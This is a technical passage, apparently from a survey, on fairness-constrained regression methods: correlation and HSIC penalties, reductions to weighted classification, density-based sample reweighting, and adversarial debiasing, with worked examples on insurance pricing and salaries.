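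Group averages don't work directly for age, or for several attributes at once. *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) therefore limits R², the share of the variance in predictions explained by a linear regression on the sensitive attributes. With one attribute, R² is the squared correlation between the attribute and the prediction.

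The method begins by regressing every input on A and keeping only the residuals, U, which are uncorrelated with A. The model then predicts a·A + b·U, with all variables centred on zero, so the two parts of the prediction have separate variances:

R² = Var(a·A) / (Var(a·A) + Var(b·U)) ≤ ε

If ε is 0, the model can use only U. If ε is 1, there is no limit.

The limit isn't convex. Take two models that give A the same small weight and give U large weights of opposite sign. Both can satisfy the limit, but their average gives U no weight at all and has an R² of 1. Ordinary convex solvers can't handle such a problem. Komiyama and colleagues used a result from global optimisation to replace it with a convex one that has the same optimum:

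minimise γ subject to
Var(a·A) + Var(b·U) − 2·Cov(Y, f) ≤ γ
Var(a·A)/ε − 2·Cov(Y, f) ≤ γ

The left side of the first condition is the MSE minus a constant. Adding 1/ε times the original limit to the first condition gives the second condition and cancels the negative variance term that made the problem non-convex.

Because R² is a ratio, a model can also lower it by exaggerating differences unrelated to A. Suppose A accounts for half of the variance in an ordinary model's predictions and the limit is 10%. The most accurate model within the limit multiplies the weights on A by 0.4 and those on U by 1.2. An insurer using it would reduce the age-related part of its price differences by 60% but overstate the rest by 20%.

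A linear R² also misses curved patterns, such as the U-shaped premiums in the earlier example, for which it is zero. Komiyama and colleagues offer a kernel version for such cases and mention pricing that favours the middle-aged over both the young and the old. Petrulionyte and colleagues point out that the method's released code needs A at prediction time, both as an input and to compute U. An insurer in the European Union therefore could not legally use it to price by sex.

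### A closed-form solution with HSIC

Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, use HSIC as the penalty. For a linear model with linear kernels and centred data, the best weights have an explicit formula:

w = (XᵀX + ρI + (λ/n²) · XᵀAAᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Without the last term in the brackets, this is ridge regression, in which ρ controls how strongly the weights shrink. The last term adds shrinkage for combinations of inputs that vary with A. Each value of λ requires one matrix inversion, so trying many values takes little compute. A can have several columns, such as gender and race.

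For two groups, linear HSIC is the squared parity gap multiplied by p²(1 − p)², where p is one group's share of the population. It is therefore a mean penalty like the one derived from Calders and colleagues' constraint, but it gives the gap less weight when one group is small. For the same gap, the penalty is 163 times smaller when a group makes up 2% of customers than when it makes up half. The formula also sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so a given λ has only a tenth of the effect on a data set ten times as large.

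The non-linear version replaces the inputs and the attributes with tables of similarities between people. It still misses differences in spread. It also requires solving a system with as many equations as there are people, so doubling the data quadruples the memory and multiplies the computing time by about eight.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues tested both versions on the Adult data set, which records whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year, and on a 1987 survey of contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in Indonesia. They treated each yes/no outcome as a number, fitted a regression and converted the predictions back into classes. On Adult, the non-linear version's predictions were nearly independent of gender and race, with similar error rates. On the Indonesian data, the fairness penalty raised the classification error by 2 to 5%. Neither outcome was a quantity, so these results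 are only indirect evidence about regression.

They also found that the non-linear model achieved a better trade-off when the sensitive attribute was an input. In a simulation, its error was about 30% lower than that of an ordinary kernel model without the attribute, at the same level of dependence. A group-aware model can subtract the part of a proxy's influence that comes from group membership and keep the rest, whereas a group-blind model has to rely less on the proxy as a whole. The simulation as printed takes the logarithm of a variable that is negative half the time, so the 30% figure is hard to reproduce.

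### Penalising any dependence

HGR is hard to use as a penalty because of the search over transformations described earlier. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoid the search by penalising an upper bound. At each training step they take a small batch of people and smooth their predictions and attributes into an estimated density, a technique known as kernel density estimation. From that density they can calculate the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the joint density departs from independence:

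χ² = ∫∫ p(f, a)² / (p(f) · p(a)) df da − 1 ≥ HGR²

The bound holds because χ² is the sum of the squares of the singular values used to compute HGR in the discrete case, excluding the largest, which is always 1. Training can use the gradient of χ² without computing singular values. For normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.3, χ² is 0.099 and HGR² is 0.090, so the bound is tight. At a correlation of 0.9, the values are 4.26 and 0.81, so the penalty far exceeds HGR² when dependence is strong.

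Mary and colleagues report that their penalty compared well with earlier methods on binary attributes and could also protect continuous ones. It also applies to separation if the densities are conditional on the outcome. Its main weakness is the density estimate, which can be poor when a batch is small or A has many dimensions. For attributes with only a few values, *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) penalises HGR² directly. Its method alternates between finding the second singular vector of the probability table and taking a training step. However, the version developed in detail is for classifiers, and it requires the predictions to have only a few values as well.

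HGR ignores scale, so halving every difference in premiums does not lower it. The model has to reduce the share of the variation that relates to A. For normally distributed variables, HGR² equals R², so the model can also lower HGR by exaggerating other differences, as described above for Komiyama and colleagues' limit.

Independence is also a stricter standard than many fairness complaints require. Petrulionyte and colleagues note that groups on the job site mentioned earlier may differ in how much they want remote work or flexible hours. An independence penalty would also remove differences in recommendations that reflect these preferences, which would reduce accuracy further.

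### Demographic parity as a series of weighted problems

For an attribute with a few groups, Agarwal and colleagues enforce demographic parity without estimating any densities. They scale outcomes and predictions to run from 0 to 1 and limit the difference between each group and the whole population at every threshold z:

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε

There are infinitely many thresholds, so they round predictions down to a grid of N values, which leaves N thresholds to check. Rounding adds at most 1/N to the loss. Their experiments used N = 40 and two groups, which gave 160 constraints, one in each direction for each group and threshold.

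Agarwal and colleagues then treat a numerical prediction as a series of yes/no decisions about whether it passes each threshold. They assign a cost to passing each threshold so that the costs of all the thresholds passed add up to the loss, apart from a constant and a factor of N. With half the squared error as the loss, the cost of passing threshold z is z − y. For a person whose outcome y is 0.5, passing 0.3 has a cost of −0.2, which is a gain, and passing 0.8 has a cost of 0.3.

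Fairness then enters as an adjustment to these costs. Each constraint has a multiplier, which acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm sets for itself. If group 1 passes 0.6 too often, the multiplier for that constraint rises, and passing 0.6 becomes more expensive for members of group 1 and cheaper for everyone else:

adjusted cost = (z − y) + N·λ(A, z)/P(A) − N·Σₐ λ(a, z)

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the only non-zero multiplier is 0.01, for group 1 at 0.6. With N = 40, a prediction that passes 0.6 adds 0.4 to the loss for a member of group 1 and subtracts 0.4 for a member of the other group.

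Training a classifier on these costs requires a copy of each person's data for every threshold, so 1,000 people become 40,000 examples. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues also tried finding the prediction with the lowest total adjusted cost for each person and using it as a new target in ordinary least squares. In the example, someone in group 1 with an outcome of 0.65 gets a target of 0.575, just below the threshold. Someone in the other group with an outcome of 0.5 gets a target of 0.6, because the discount there outweighs the cost of passing the three grid points in between.

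In each of many rounds, the algorithm trains a model on the current costs, checks which constraints the model violates, and raises or lowers the multipliers accordingly. It stops when neither a new model nor new multipliers would improve on the current ones by more than a set tolerance. The result is a collection of models, and each prediction comes from one of them chosen at random.

Randomisation allows the method to guarantee a solution close to the best possible one, but it means that two identical customers may receive different premiums. The guarantee covers the version based on classification but not the least-squares shortcut, which is a heuristic. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the possible error in a group's constraint depends on the group's size.

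Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 48,842 people from Adult, 20,649 law students and the communities in the crime data, using half of each data set for training and half for testing. They also ran it on random samples of 2,000 from the two larger sets. The method substantially reduced disparity with little effect on the loss, except in the crime data, where the trade-off was steeper. For law school grades and crime rates, it did better than a linear model that had zero correlation with race. On Adult, where the task was to predict a probability, a simpler method designed for classifiers was slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

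The least-squares shortcut usually did as well as the classification version and was much faster. On data from 1,000 law students, one training round took 3.5 seconds with least squares and 18.9 seconds with classification. Ensembles of decision trees took about 3.6 seconds with least squares but badly overfitted the small data sets. The same framework handles bounded group loss by giving more weight to groups whose loss is above the ceiling.

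### Penalising the average at every attribute value

Petrulionyte and colleagues return to comparing average predictions, but their method allows neural networks and sensitive attributes with many continuous dimensions. Their objective is MSE + λ · DPVar. This is hard to minimize because DPVar depends on the average prediction at each value of A, which is unknown and changes whenever the model does.

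They handle this with two nested problems, each using half of the training data. On one half, the inner step fits h, the regression that estimates these averages, to the model's current predictions. The outer step then updates the model's parameters, ω, and uses the other half to measure accuracy. After each update, h trains for a few more steps to catch up with the new model. The gradient for the outer step is:

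∇F = 2·E[(f(X) − Y) · ∂f(X)/∂ω] + 2λ·E[(h(A) − μ) · ∂f(X)/∂ω]

Here μ is the overall average of h. The first term is the usual gradient of the MSE. The second term lowers predictions for people whose attribute value has a mean prediction above μ and raises them for people whose attribute value has one below μ. It doesn't contain the derivative of h, because a change in the model moves the average prediction at A = a by the average change in predictions there.

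Together, the two terms amount to training on a shifted target, Y − λ(h(A) − μ). In the earlier example, drivers of 20 pay 700 euros and the overall average is 500. With a weight of 1, their target is initially 200 euros below their actual costs. The shift shrinks as their average premium falls, and if the model can set any premium for each age, their premium settles at 600. For such a model, each age's distance from the overall average is divided by 1 + λ, so a weight of 1 halves these distances and reduces DPVar from 8,000 to 2,000.

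Petrulionyte and colleagues call this version functional bilevel optimisation (FBO). A second version, iterative differentiation (ITD), takes several more training steps for h and differentiates through all of them. ITD tracks how h responds to the model more directly, but it needs more memory and took about five times as long to train on the crime data (47 seconds versus 9).

Both versions have two drawbacks that simpler penalties avoid. First, the half of the data used to train h is left out of the accuracy term, so only 600 of the 1,200 training communities in the crime data were available for learning to predict crime. Second, h limits how well the penalty works, because the outer step is not penalized for a difference that h fails to detect.

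DPVar doesn't penalize differences in spread, which can be an advantage. In the simulated problem described earlier, as the penalty's weight grows from 0 to 9, the best linear model's weight on the input whose average varies with A falls from 0.98 to 0.10, while its weight on the input whose spread varies stays at 2. The model's MSE is 0.03 without a penalty and 1.01 with full mean parity. Full independence would require the linear model to ignore both inputs, which would raise its MSE to 6.01. As in the earlier salary example, though, the remaining difference in spread would lead to unequal selection rates at a high cut-off.

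## Reweighting the training data

Reweighting keeps the ordinary loss and changes how much each training example counts:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Most regression software accepts weights on training examples, so the developer doesn't have to change the rest of the training code. The developer needs the sensitive attribute only to calculate the weights, so the finished model can make predictions without it.

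Whether weights change a model's predictions depends on what the weights vary with. Given unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any pattern predicts:

f(x) = E[w·Y | X = x] / E[w | X = x]

If w depends only on the inputs, it cancels, and the model predicts the same average outcome as it would without weights. The weights can change the predictions only if they vary among people with the same inputs, as they can when they depend on the outcome or on an attribute that the model doesn't receive.

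### From counts to densities

The standard rule comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, and makes the weights depend on both the attribute and the outcome:

w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

Kamiran and Calders weight each person with attribute a and outcome y by the share of people who would have both if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women were hired. If hiring were unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 30% of the applicants. They actually make up 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5. After weighting, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes, the same as the overall rate before. For learning methods that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in which people with higher weights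 appear more often.

Their rule estimates probabilities by counting, which fails when the outcome is continuous. If each of n drivers has a different claims total, P(y) and P(a, y) are both 1/n for every driver, and the weight reduces to P(a). If 80% of the drivers are men, every man gets a weight of 0.8 and every woman 0.2, regardless of their claims. If the attribute is continuous too, such as age in days, everyone gets the same weight and the reweighting has no effect. The code produces no error in either case.

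One solution is to sort the outcomes into bins and count the people in each. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) places the boundaries at quantiles so that every bin holds the same number of people. It uses the bins only to compute the weights, while the loss still uses exact outcomes. The paper tested this on 2,883 Facebook posts scored for emotional tone and divided into four bins, and reweighting had hardly any effect. It used the weight 1/P(a, bin), which also gives every group the same total weight. Because 49% of the posts' authors were women, this weighting differs little here from Kamiran and Calders' rule.

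Binning the outcome leaves some of its association with group, because the groups' average outcomes can still differ within a bin. If two equally large groups have normally distributed outcomes whose averages are one standard deviation apart, weights based on four bins leave about 14% of that difference. More bins would leave less, but each would contain fewer people.

Xi and Yu avoid bins by estimating densities. Their algorithm, FairReweighing, works as follows:

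1. For each person, estimate the density of their attribute value, ρ(aᵢ), the density of their outcome, ρ(yᵢ), and the joint density of the pair, ρ(aᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Set wᵢ = ρ(aᵢ) · ρ(yᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ, yᵢ).
3. Train any regression model on the weighted data.

There are two versions of the first step. The neighbour version counts the people within a fixed radius. The kernel version places a small bell curve, K, on every data point and adds up the curves:

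ρ(y) = (1/(nh)) Σⱼ K((y − yⱼ)/h)

The bandwidth, h, sets the width of the curves. Xi and Yu used cross-validation to choose a radius of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.2. They mention standardising the variables only for the kernel version, but the neighbour version needs it too, because a radius of 0.5 is tiny for claims in euros but half the possible range of a crime rate scaled from 0 to 1.

Density estimation seems to work well in simple cases. Xi and Yu used gender, age and height to predict how high each of 5,000 simulated people could jump. Both versions' density estimates had a 0.99 correlation with the true densities. Weights computed from the true densities reduced Ĉ_sep, Xi and Yu's separation measure, from 0.089 to 0.002 for gender, and weights computed from the estimates reduced it to 0.008. With a yes/no outcome and two groups, FairReweighing gave the same results as the original rule.

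In practice the bandwidth acts similarly to a trade-off weight, though Xi and Yu count having no such weight to tune as an advantage of the method. A very wide bandwidth flattens all the densities, which brings every weight close to 1. A very narrow one leaves each person with no neighbour but themselves, so when both variables are continuous it produces the same equal weights as counting. The reweighting is strongest somewhere in between, and Xi and Yu chose their bandwidth by its effect on Ĉ_sep in the training data.

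### What the weights guarantee

The weights do make outcome and attribute independent in the weighted data. Multiplying the original density by the weight gives:

w(a, y) · p(x, a, y) = p(a) · p(y) · p(x | a, y)

Summing the reweighted distribution over all inputs x gives p(a) · p(y), so the attribute a and the outcome y are independent. Reweighting does not change the overall distributions of outcomes and of the attribute, or the distribution of inputs among people who share an attribute value and an outcome.

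However, the weights apply only to the training data, not to the people the finished model makes predictions for. Kamiran and Calders wanted demographic parity, and argued that a classifier trained on data without discrimination would probably discriminate less. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee parity. If the inputs determine the outcome exactly, a flexible model will predict every outcome correctly with or without weights, so its predictions will keep any difference in outcomes between the groups.

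Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested the original reweighting rule on five kinds of classifier in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, using the Adult data and records of criminal defendants. They report that reweighting removed a decision tree's bias on measures of separation but not on measures of parity, while the other four classifiers mostly changed little. The tree's bias also vanished on the Theil index, which for a yes/no outcome is zero only if every prediction is correct. A tree can achieve that on training data it has memorised, but not on new people, so the result probably reflects how they scored the tree and not the weights.

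Xi and Yu claim in a proposition that a model trained with FairReweighing satisfies separation, rather than parity, on its training data if the inputs are independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Under that assumption, p(x | a, y) equals p(x | y), and the weighted density becomes p(a) · p(x, y). The attribute is then independent of the inputs and the outcome in the weighted data, so a group-aware model learns to ignore it and predicts E[Y | X].

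The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the inputs are independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Under that assumption, any prediction computed from those inputs alone is independent of the attribute in the same way, so every group-blind model already satisfies separation, even one with random parameters. The weighted group-aware model is also identical to the model that ordinary regression would produce if the developer deleted the attribute. The proposition therefore shows only that the weights cancel a model's direct use of A. Xi and Yu's experiments don't include an unweighted group-blind model, so they can't show how much of the improvement in separation required weights.

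Real proxies violate the assumption. Among drivers with the same claims, for example, the type of car may still reveal the driver's sex. To see what the weights do then, it helps to write out the prediction of a flexible group-aware model trained on weighted data:

f(x, a) = ∫ y · p(y) · p(x | a, y) dy / ∫ p(y) · p(x | a, y) dy

This formula has p(y) where an ordinary group-aware model has p(y | a), so the weights replace each group's own distribution of outcomes with that of the whole population. A model with imperfect inputs pulls its predictions towards an average, and the weights change that average from the group's to the population's.

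Suppose men earn 66,000 on average and women 54,000, the groups are equal in size, and salaries are normally distributed with the same spread in both. The inputs let the model cover, on average, 80% of the distance from the group average to a person's true salary. Among people who earn 60,000, an ordinary group-aware model predicts 61,200 for men and 58,800 for women on average, because it pulls each prediction towards the group average. With the weights, it predicts 60,000 on average for both.

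Reweighting doesn't help a group-blind model correct for a biased input. For example, if women's performance ratings were five points lower than those of men with the same salary, the weighted model would still give women lower predictions than those men.

In other cases the weights do help a group-blind model. The insurer in the earlier example charges 560 euros for a powerful car and 460 for a small one only because the type of car is correlated with the driver's sex. If men's and women's claims overlap, weighting the data removes the link between cost and sex, and therefore the link between cost and car. The insurer then charges 510 euros for both cars.

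Separation can also fail in a way that weights of this kind cannot repair. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of salaries, so every weight is 1, but the inputs describe women's work less precisely. On average, the model's predictions move 80% of the way from the overall average to the actual salary for men, but only 50% of the way for women. If the overall average is 60,000, men who earn 80,000 get an average prediction of 76,000, and women who earn the same get 70,000. Reweighting does not change this gap of 6,000, because salary and sex are already independent in the data.

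### Effective sample size and empty cells

Unequal weights make a model's estimates noisier, as if the data set had shrunk. The usual measure of this is Kish's effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The ten job applicants have an effective sample size of 8.3, partly because the one rejected man has a fifth of the total weight. The effective sample size falls quickly as the outcome and attribute become more closely related. For two equally large groups with normally distributed outcomes and means δ standard deviations apart, the ratio n_eff/n is about 4/(3 + exp(δ²)). For a continuous attribute that has a correlation r with the outcome, both normally distributed, the ratio is √(1 − 4r²)/(1 − r²).

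| Relation between outcome and attribute | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Two groups, averages 0.5 standard deviations apart | 93% |
| Two groups, 1 standard deviation apart | 70% |
| Two groups, 2 standard deviations apart | 7% |
| Continuous attribute, correlation 0.3 | 88% |
| Continuous attribute, correlation 0.4 | 71% |
| Continuous attribute, correlation 0.5 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5 or more, the exact weights have infinite variance. Every weight is finite in practice when it is computed from smoothed densities, but a few people with unusual combinations, such as very old drivers with very high claims in a market where claims fall with age, can still dominate the fit.

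A developer can preserve more of the effective sample size, n_eff, by making the weights less extreme. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes a method that does this while weighting samples to make a model's inputs uncorrelated, so that their importance is easier to interpret. The method keeps n_eff/n above a chosen threshold, and a higher threshold leaves more of the correlation in place. Fairness weights involve the same trade-off between effective sample size and the strength of the correction. A simple way to adjust the balance is to raise every weight to a power between 0, which gives ordinary training, and 1, which gives the full correction.

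Reweighting can't make up for a combination that is missing from the data. If no woman in the training data earns more than 150,000, no woman in the weighted data will either, and salary remains associated with sex. Downsampling, which deletes people until the groups are balanced, works even worse. Han and colleagues point out that a single missing combination would require deleting the entire training set. When they downsampled the Facebook posts, the resulting model's predictions had zero correlation with the outcomes.

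Each added attribute leaves fewer records per cell. Four outcome bins, two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 160 cells, so 2,883 posts would leave an average of 18 per cell. Kernel densities don't need cells, but they also become unreliable when data are sparse. Xi and Yu applied FairReweighing to three attributes at once, the Black, white and Asian shares of each community's population in the crime data. With the kernel version, Ĉ_sep fell from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share, while the MSE rose by about a third, from 0.020 to 0.027.

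### Weights that depend only on the group

Bounded group loss leads to a simpler kind of weight, which is the same for everyone in a group. Agarwal and colleagues allow each group its own ceiling, ζₐ. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on person i, nₐ for the size of group a, and λₐ ≥ 0 for a multiplier attached to the group's ceiling. The Lagrangian, which combines the loss and the ceilings in one expression, is:

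L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + Σₐ λₐ · [(1/nₐ) Σ_{i in group a} ℓᵢ − ζₐ]

Each person's loss appears once in the overall average and once in the group's average. Collecting these terms gives:

L = Σₐ Σ_{i in group a} (1/n + λₐ/nₐ) · ℓᵢ − Σₐ λₐζₐ

The last sum doesn't depend on the model, so for any given multipliers, training is an ordinary regression in which each member of group a has a weight of 1/n + λₐ/nₐ. If 100 of 1,000 customers belong to a minority, a multiplier of 0.1 for that group doubles its members' weight from 0.001 to 0.002.

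The algorithm updates the multipliers in rounds, as in Agarwal and colleagues' parity method. A ceiling on a group's loss may be impossible to meet, whereas any constant prediction satisfies demographic parity. The algorithm therefore checks the constraints at the end and returns no model if they aren't met. Otherwise it returns a random mixture of models, as the parity method does. With squared error, a developer can avoid the randomness by averaging the models' predictions, which can't raise any group's expected loss because squared error is convex.

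Group weights have an effect only if the model has to compromise between groups. A flexible group-aware model doesn't, since it can fit each group separately, and it predicts E[Y | X, A] whatever positive weights the groups have. If a group's loss is above the ceiling because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available inputs, extra weight won't reduce it. A flexible group-blind model does compromise, and the weights, written wₐ, shift the balance:

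f(x) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | x) · E[Y | x, a] / Σₐ wₐ · P(a | x)

If the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known, the averages E[Y | x, a] are the same for every group a, and the weights again cancel. In the car insurance example they differ, because men cost 600 euros and women 400. Doubling women's weight lowers the price of insuring the powerful car from 560 euros to 533 and the small car from 460 to 435. Both prices move closer to what women cost, but the difference between them only falls from 100 euros to 98. So group weights can reduce a group's errors while leaving a proxy almost as influential as before.

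### Why weights can fade in large networks

All of these weights affect models most predictably when the model can't fit every training example. A straight line can't fit a curved relationship everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits poorly. A large neural network may be able to fit every example exactly, which leaves no training error for the weights to shift between examples.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to classify images as cats or dogs, varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly influenced the networks early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting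 point. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that using regularisation to restore the effect makes the strength of the weighting depend on an unrelated setting.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory for classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises it as showing that weighting common losses can speed up training but doesn't change the resulting model.

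*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives the key result for regression. ERM means ordinary unweighted training. The paper first considers a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds some multiple of every example's inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the examples' inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits all the outcomes, so weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point end with the same parameters.

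Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, as long as the weights settle at positive values. L2 regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably. If the training error stays below ε, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of 784 parameters trained on six images of digits. Weighted and unweighted training led to the same model at a regularisation strength of 0.1, but to different models at a strength of 10.

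Bounded group loss has a related problem when a network fits every training example. The network then has zero training loss in every group, so it meets any ceiling and the multipliers do not rise. Its loss on new members of a small group may still be far above the ceiling.

These results matter less for the models that many insurers and public agencies use. A linear model with 20 inputs can't fit 36,000 premiums exactly, so reweighting the data still affects the fit. The theory also assumes that training continues indefinitely. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses the early phase of training, when reweighting does have an effect, for overparameterised models under squared loss, but leaves behaviour on test data to future work. Zhai and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping. They cite experiments in which it helped on some easy tasks but gave no significant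 advantage over ordinary training in real applications.

Another option is to freeze a trained network and retrain only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* studies this approach when the layer has fewer parameters than there are training examples. The layer then can't fit every example, so the example weights matter again. Xi and Yu tried FairReweighing on a large image network that predicted people's attractiveness ratings for 5,500 faces. They acknowledge that the test was uninformative because the network's predictions barely violated separation even before reweighting.

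Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, object to fixing the weights in advance, because a preset formula ignores the model and the loss that will use them. They train three networks together, one to set the weights, one to predict the outcome, and one to act as an adversary. People whose inputs are informative about the attribute but not about the outcome receive low weights. The method is designed for classification and has no tested version for continuous outcomes.

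## Training against an adversary

A fairness penalty requires a formula for the disparity. Adversarial training instead measures the disparity by how well an adversary can predict A from the model's output, and trains the model to make those predictions worse. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a version that later work on regression has adapted.

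### The update rule

The predictor can be any model f(X) that trains by gradient descent, from a linear regression to a neural network. Its loss, L_P, is the MSE in a regression. The adversary has its own parameters and its own loss, L_A, which measures how badly it predicts A. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run a batch of people through the predictor and give its outputs to the adversary.
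2. Adjust the adversary's parameters to lower L_A.
3. Adjust the predictor's parameters by a small step in the direction opposite to:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − λ∇L_A

All three gradients are with respect to the predictor's parameters. The first term lowers the prediction error. The middle term, the projection, removes any part of the first term that lies along the adversary's gradient. The last term raises the adversary's error.

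Suppose an insurer's model has one weight for the car's power and one for mileage, and the accuracy step would raise them by 3 and 4. The adversary's error rises fastest if the weight on power falls, and with λ = 1 the last term lowers that weight by 1. Without the projection, the weights change by +2 and +4, so the weight on power rises and the adversary's predictions improve. The projection cancels the rise of 3 in the weight on power, so the changes become −1 and +4. Zhang and colleagues keep the last term because the projection alone never raises the adversary's error, and random variation between batches would probably let that error fall.

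The projection also changes the effect of λ. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* omits the projection and minimises L_P − λL_A, so a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh some disparity. With the projection, the predictor's update excludes gains in accuracy along the adversary's gradient, and λ mainly sets how fast the disparity shrinks. A developer who wants a compromise between accuracy and fairness will find the version without the projection easier to control. The pricing paper also updates the adversary several times for each update of the predictor, which makes L_A a better measure of the remaining dependence.

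The adversary's inputs determine which criterion the training enforces:

| Input to the adversary | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Demographic parity |
| Prediction and true outcome | Separation |
| Prediction error | Equalised residuals |

When the goal is separation, the adversary can usually predict A to some extent from the outcome alone, so the predictor can remove only the information about A that its own output adds. Grari and colleagues proposed the version for equalised residuals.

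As with penalties, the predictor can be group-aware or group-blind. Zhang and colleagues show the benefit of a group-aware model in a small simulation with a yes/no outcome. One input is the group (0 or 1), and the other is a noisy measurement that averages one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary model gives both inputs a weight of 0.7. The adversarially trained model gives the measurement a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, which cancels the difference between the groups.

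They also trained a classifier on the Adult data set, aiming for separation between men and women. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The share of low-earning women it wrongly classed as high earners rose from 2.5% to 6.5%, while the share for low-earning men fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, so the gap narrowed partly because the classifier made more errors about women. In their only test with a continuous output, they trained a model to predict word vectors in analogy puzzles, using a linear adversary.

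### What the propositions guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trained adversary does no better than one that ignores the prediction. The conditions are:

- L_A is convex in the adversary's parameters, U, and concave in the predictor's parameters, W.
- For some parameters W₀, the predictor gives everyone the same output.
- For some parameters U₀, the adversary ignores the prediction, and no other parameters do better when the predictor's output is constant.
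- Both models converge, to W* and U*.

The proof is a chain of inequalities:

L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀)

The first inequality holds because the adversary would otherwise have moved towards U₀, and the second because the predictor would otherwise have moved towards W₀. The third follows from the definition of U₀. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all its terms are equal.

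Two further propositions connect this result to fairness, assuming that A is discrete and the adversary is powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss. If the adversary predicts A no better than it could from group frequencies alone, the predictor satisfies demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the outcome and predicts A no better than it could from the outcome alone, the predictor satisfies separation. Zhang and colleagues extend both propositions to continuous attributes by replacing probabilities with densities.

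They acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet the convexity and concavity conditions. Much simpler models can fail them too. If the predictor is w·X and a least-squares adversary multiplies it by u, then L_A = E[(A − u·w·X)²]. This is convex in w, whereas the proposition needs it to be concave. Convergence is another strong assumption, since adversarial training is often unstable. The propositions therefore describe the result of successful training, but they don't guarantee that a realistic model will reach it.

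### A linear adversary is a correlation penalty

When the adversary is a linear regression, its best loss has a simple formula. Suppose it predicts A as c + u·f(X), and let ρ be the correlation between the prediction and A. With the best values of c and u, its mean squared error is:

L_A = Var(A) · (1 − ρ²)

Substituting this into L_P − λL_A gives the predictor's objective:

MSE + λ · Var(A) · ρ² − λ · Var(A)

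The last term doesn't depend on the predictor, so training against a fully updated linear adversary is the same as penalizing the squared correlation ρ² with weight λ · Var(A). With one attribute, ρ² is the R² that Komiyama and colleagues limit, so the adversary has the same weaknesses as their method, such as missing U-shaped patterns. If the adversary also receives the outcome, ρ becomes the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after a linear adjustment for the outcome.

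A developer who wants only this kind of fairness can compute ρ² directly on each batch, which gives the same penalty without training an adversary.

### When linear dependence is the whole problem

In some applications, removing linear dependence is enough. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, adapted the method for researchers who estimate forest cover from satellite images and then use the estimates to study, for example, the effect of roads. If the model overestimates forest far from roads and underestimates it near them, the study will attribute the errors to the roads. Leaving aside ordinary confounding, a linear regression of the estimates on the treatment T (here, roads) gives on average:

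coefficient = true effect + Cov(error, T) / Var(T)

The criterion depends only on the covariance between the error and the treatment, so it is a linear version of equalised residuals with the treatment in place of the sensitive attribute.

Sanford and colleagues reverse the direction of the adversary's regression, so that it predicts the errors from the treatment. Its loss is the part of the squared error that the treatment doesn't explain. They prove that if this loss rises while overall accuracy stays the same, the bias shrinks. But accuracy need not stay the same. If the main loss is the MSE, the objective works out as:

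MSE − λ·L_A = (1 − λ) · MSE + λ · (part of the MSE that the treatment explains)

At λ = 1, overall accuracy drops out of the objective, and above 1 training favours larger errors as long as they are unrelated to the treatment. This explains why a high weight can produce useless predictions, as Sanford and colleagues warn. Coin flips, for example, would satisfy the constraint. For λ between 0 and 1, the method is equivalent to an ordinary penalty on the explained part with weight λ/(1 − λ).

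They also propose a simpler penalty on the covariance itself:

MSE + λ · |Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄) · errorᵢ|

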